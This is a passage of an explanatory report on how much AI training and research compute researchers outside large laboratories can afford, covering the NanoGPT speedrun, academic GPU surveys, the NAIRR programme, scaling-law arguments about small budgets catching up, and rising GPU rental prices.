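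The evidence is thinner for larger models. GPT-3 took 14.8 days to train on 10,000 V100 GPUs, and *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that OpenAI could now match it in under an hour on an equivalent cluster. This would take about 170 times fewer FLOP, though the paper describes the estimate as very uncertain.

### Why catching up is cheaper

OpenAI spent $43,000 to find out how well a next-word predictor of GPT-2's size would write, which nobody knew in 2018. Karpathy already knew this, as well as what score to aim for and roughly what network would reach it, so he could stop the run as soon as it reached that score.

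He could also use ideas that other people had paid to find. METR classified all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total speedup of 31 times. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later records. The contestants spent the first months catching up with published research, and their progress slowed once they had to do their own.

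METR points out that the leaderboard also shows only ideas that worked, and that nobody knows how many attempts lie behind each. METR (2026) later put the human labour behind each additional 1% of speed at very roughly 2,500 dollars. On a 77-second run, 1% saves about half a cent in compute rental, so the discovery pays for itself only after half a million runs, or if it also works on much larger models. AI agents had done little to change this by July 2026. METR spent over 10,000 dollars on them and estimated that they were better value than people only for budgets of up to about 3,000 dollars.

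A newcomer can download the winning program, the training text and the tools, and pay for little besides GPU time. But some of these downloads depend on models that are newer than GPT-2 and cost far more to train. For example, Hugging Face chose the pages in FineWeb-Edu, the text nanochat first used, with a classifier trained on the judgements of a 70-billion-weight model.

Low prices help most with small experiments. Karpathy tests most changes on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes for around $2. He says that many ideas carry over to larger models but some don't, and that settings tuned on a small model have to be checked at full size. That check now costs about $40 for a GPT-2-class model. A recent frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP takes over two million times as much compute as nanochat did in January.

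## What a researcher outside the large laboratories can afford

Most academics work at a scale much closer to Karpathy's $73 model than to a frontier run. The compute they can buy falls further behind the frontier every year, yet a good gaming card can run models nearly as capable as the best ones from a year ago.

### Four GPUs for a few days

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked at who wrote 171,394 papers at 57 computer-science conferences. Large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities became more prominent after deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities to unequal access to compute.

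*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the models in the top quarter by training compute in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. The gap between academia and industry was smaller in the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry authors used machines five times as powerful on average, but only about 30% of those teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

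In April 2024 Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for one project. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. The sample is small, and because respondents were recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, it may over-represent researchers who are dissatisfied with their access to computing.

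A larger survey gave the same number, a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks, and extracted hardware details from several thousand papers. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days. Published GPU counts tend to be too low, since 65 of the 140 authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they reported.

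Academic hardware is improving quickly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the papers that reported GPU model and count, the median peak speed rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the speed of four A100s. This is a larger gain than Schmidhuber's rule predicts, because researchers switched to newer chips and also used more of them. But only 38.5% of the papers reported enough detail to be counted, and some of those came from companies.

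Four A100s running at half their peak speed for 123 days do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train GPT-2 more than three times, but only 1/15,000 of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Many researchers have far less. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex work. The rest rely on limited free tools and wait about six days for each round of an experiment, compared with 30 minutes in rich countries.

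### What fits on academic machines

Khandelwal's team also measured how long academic machines would take to train well-known models from scratch. They tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques each time. For each combination, they found the largest batch that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run.

The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Training it on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings found by tuning. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, less than half the original 192.

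| Machine | Price in 2024 | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090 gaming cards | $4,000 | 18 days | 109 days | 2.8 years | 20 years |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 3 days | 18 days | 71 days | 170 days |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 1 day | 4 days | 15 days | 32 days |

A group with four A100s can therefore train a billion-weight model if it devotes its machine to the job for most of a month. It can't realistically train a model with seven billion weights, a common size for open models, let alone train ten of them to compare ten methods.

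### Public compute

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on computers at federal centres and at companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR's operations centre, which pays mainly for coordination and user support.

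The best available figures for NAIRR's size come from a blog for grant applicants. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reports about 900 teams in two and a half years and a combined capacity of about 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If that capacity is for 16-bit arithmetic, an equal split would give each team the equivalent of about four H100s. A single 10^26 FLOP run would take the whole system about two years at 40% of peak speed.

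The NSF is also spending 457 million dollars over ten years on a computing facility in Texas. Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, call it the largest academic computing commitment in American history and compare it to a few weeks of spending by one of the largest cloud companies. That comparison understates the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is 457 million about every four days.

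Some countries provide more compute per researcher. Khandelwal's team found that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s, not the 1,000 a respondent had reported. That is more than twice NAIRR's reported capacity, in a country of nine million people.

Public compute also tends to go to universities that already have a lot. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. In a survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, most AI researchers said government grants would be useful, while fewer chose compute. Those who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough.

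### How fast the frontier moves away

The six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues found is fourfold growth in training compute a year. Epoch AI's later estimate is 4.4-fold, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use fivefold. Suppose fivefold growth continues while compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold since 2023. After ten years:

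fixed budget: 1.49^10 ≈ 54 times as much compute

frontier: 5^10 ≈ 9.8 million times as much compute

The gap would widen about 180,000-fold. At 4.1-fold growth, a more cautious reading of the same data, it would widen about 25,000-fold.

The compute used in leading training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for ten years. With compute per dollar improving by 49% a year, each year's leading run would cost 3.4 times as much as the last. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $190 million at October 2026 rental prices. At that rate of growth, the leading run would cost about $80 billion five years later and about $35 trillion after ten years, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output.

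The growth in spending could plausibly last another four or five years. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from 433 million dollars in 2023 to an annual rate near 40 billion, and OpenAI's about threefold. If the growth continued, a single training run would cost as much as Anthropic's entire current annual compute bill in about four and a half years. Beyond that, the companies would need more revenue than any AI company has today.

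If spending grew for five more years and then stopped growing, the gap would be about 425 times wider than it is now, and it would stay that wide because both sides gain equally from cheaper chips.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gap in compute will grow, but argue that the gap in performance will shrink. A "meek" model, in their terms, is one trained on a fixed budget. They start from a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, for the lowest loss a language model can reach with C FLOP of training:

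L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above 1.7 by about 30%, so early increases lower the loss a lot and later ones very little.

Effective compute means compute after counting better methods. On a fixed budget it grows 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware (g_h) and 2.8-fold from better algorithms (g_a). Frontier laboratories get both and also increase their spending 3.57-fold a year (g_i). If both sides start with C0 and α = 0.155, the gap in loss after t years is

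gap = 1070 × C0^(−α) × [(g_h g_a)^(−αt) − (g_h g_a g_i)^(−αt)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, the frontier's faster, so the gap first grows and then closes. Setting its slope to zero gives the year in which it is widest:

t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i) ≈ 3.3 years

The table works this through for two developers who both start by spending 1,000 dollars, which Gundlach and colleagues take to buy 10^20 FLOP.

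| Years since start | Frontier's compute, relative to fixed budget | Loss on fixed budget | Loss at frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 times | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

After ten years the frontier laboratory has 340,000 times the outside researcher's compute, but the researcher's small model is only slightly worse at predicting the next token. Its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 6.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 5.6 for the frontier model.

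Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 2017 was the last year when 1,000 dollars was enough to pay for a leading model, so the gap for that budget should have peaked around 2020. For a budget like GPT-2's, the gap should have peaked in the early or mid-2020s.

### Testing the assumptions

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling formula, the peak comes nine or ten years after the start. By year ten, the frontier run in the table would use around 3 × 10^31 effective FLOP, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that size.

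Gundlach and colleagues also assume that better algorithms help small and large runs equally. Gundlach's later work on methods from 2012 to 2023 found slower progress for small models, about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve at that rate for the fixed budget and still improve 2.8-fold a year for the frontier, small budgets would still catch up, but the gap would peak at 0.35 instead of 0.20 and take about 18 years, nearly half a career, to fall to 0.09. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow the catch-up further.

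Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the formula covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning or on text that other models have written, and nobody knows whether returns diminish in the same way for these methods.

The biggest question is whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three researchers behind the earlier paper, concludes that the answer depends on how people measure ability. If a score has a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, small budgets eventually catch up. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than log(log C).

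The double logarithm comes from the growth rates. Suppose the frontier's compute grows as b^t and the fixed budget's as a^t. The gap between their logarithms, t log b and t log a, keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference, log(log b / log a). A score that rises faster with compute than this boundary case leaves the small budget permanently behind.

Two scores for the same model can fall on opposite sides of that line. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%, and any error ruins the task. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time, a difference that may not matter much to the user. But the longest task the first model can finish half the time is 69 steps, compared with 693 for the second.

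Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their fixed-budget model follows the frontier's path at 55% of its speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas imply that by 2033 the frontier's horizon will be about 14,000 hours of human work and the fixed-budget model's will be 67 hours. On four-hour tasks, however, the frontier model would succeed 99.9% of the time and the fixed-budget model 92%. They call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

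The argument is reassuring for researchers with a fixed goal, such as building a model that transcribes a language reliably. It is not very reassuring for those who need to produce the best result in the world or publish first, because someone with slightly more compute can still win.

There is little data so far. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the gap narrowed quickly. When they compared models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew.

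### Running a model that someone else trained

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper compute. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. If the price of compute falls tenfold, a model that cost $1 million to train now costs $100,000, so a well-funded university group can build one. A company that still spends $100 million can train a model with ten times as much compute as before. In their scenario, the biggest spender always reaches a new ability first and has gone on to more advanced ones by the time a smaller developer catches up to it.

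Most researchers don't need to train the model, and running a model gets cheaper much faster than chips do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on difficult tests had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under 2,500 dollars, could run open models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to the tests (Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the estimate).

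A year's lag is short compared with the decades that earlier researchers waited. But it depends on companies continuing to release the weights of models that cost them far more than 2,500 dollars to train. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open Llama models most. If companies stopped releasing such models, a lone researcher would be back to training on four GPUs, and the delay could grow from months to many years.

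### Research that needs frontier scale, and research that doesn't

Almost half of the foundation-model papers that Hao's team classified were about running finished models, and another 36% were about adapting them. Only 13% were about pre-training, the initial training from scratch, and these used significantly more GPUs than the others.

Studying how a large model works inside usually takes far less compute than training it. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a national project at Northeastern University that will let outside researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. It also describes KnotGym, a 3D simulation in which programs learn spatial reasoning. By 2021 some 65 papers at NeurIPS, about 3% of the conference, studied or experimented with Google's BERT and related models.

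Researchers outside the large laboratories can also run controlled training experiments at small scale, and can use them to correct the large laboratories. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links pictures to text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its loss function, but more careful experiments about three years later showed that the loss function mattered less than they had thought. The Muon optimizer, from the NanoGPT speedrun, also went from small experiments to large commercial models.

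Questions about scale itself are hard to study without a large budget. Researchers can't learn from a billion-weight model whether a training method still works at 10^26 FLOP. The methods that Gundlach found to save the most compute are the hardest to spot in small experiments, because their benefit grows with the size of the run. Building a leading model also takes a frontier-scale budget. Of the 23 models with over a billion weights that Besiroglu and colleagues counted in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

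Using more GPUs doesn't seem to make a published paper much more influential. In Chen's data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported computing power but only 27–32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. These correlations cover only papers accepted at conferences, so they leave out projects abandoned for lack of compute and company work that never appeared at a conference.

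### AI agents as a lone researcher's labour

An agent that edits code, starts a training run and reads the result can take over much of the work between experiments. The clearest example from 2026 is Karpathy's agent for nanochat, which tested about 700 edits at around $2 each. That came to roughly $1,400 of GPU time, plus the cost of running the agent. A person running a dozen tests a day would have needed about two months. The changes that worked save about $5 per full training run.

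That saving would pay for the GPU time only after about 270 runs, but Karpathy also got ideas that other people can reuse. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found that agents were worse value than people once spending passed about 3,000 dollars. That limit looks like a weakness to a company with a billion-dollar budget, but a doctoral student may have no more than 3,000 dollars to spend.

Both projects gave the agent a single number to improve. They show that agents can search persistently through changes to a known program. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can choose a worthwhile question or notice that the number is the wrong one to improve, so the researcher still has to do both.

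When an agent does the work, compute becomes the limit sooner. Four A100s would take about half an hour for each of Karpathy's small tests, or about 15 days for all 700 if nobody else used the machine. A laboratory with a thousand times as many GPUs could use the same agents and run all the tests at once, finishing in about half an hour. Agents therefore help the lone researcher do more, but they also make extra GPUs more valuable to those who have them.

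### A fixed grant when rents rise

The fixed-budget calculations all assume that a dollar buys more compute each year, but in 2026 it bought less for anyone renting. The table shows how many H100-hours a $50,000 grant buys and how many times those hours would train Pythia-1B, which takes 768 GPU-hours (eight H100s for four days).

| H100 price | Rent per hour | GPU-hours for $50,000 | Complete Pythia-1B runs |
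|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 29,400 | 38 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 21,300 | 27 |
| Transactions at smaller clouds, October 2026 | $2.74 | 18,200 | 23 |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | 14,200 | 18 |

Only the two contract prices are directly comparable. At the later price, the grant bought 11 fewer training runs than it would have five months earlier, when under Schmidhuber's rule it should have bought about a fifth more GPU-hours. A student planning an experiment with three versions of a model and ten repeats of each could have afforded it in October 2025 but not in March 2026.

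Researchers who own their machines avoided this. In 2024 Khandelwal's team put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Used around the clock for five years, the purchased machine costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour before electricity and staff, compared with $1.85 for the rented one. Few individuals can keep eight GPUs busy for five years, so a department usually has to buy the machine, and people wait to use it. One respondent reported queues of up to two or three days, and another said they got much longer before conference deadlines.

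NAIRR gives out computer time instead of cash, so a researcher who already has an allocation keeps the same number of hours when the market price goes up.
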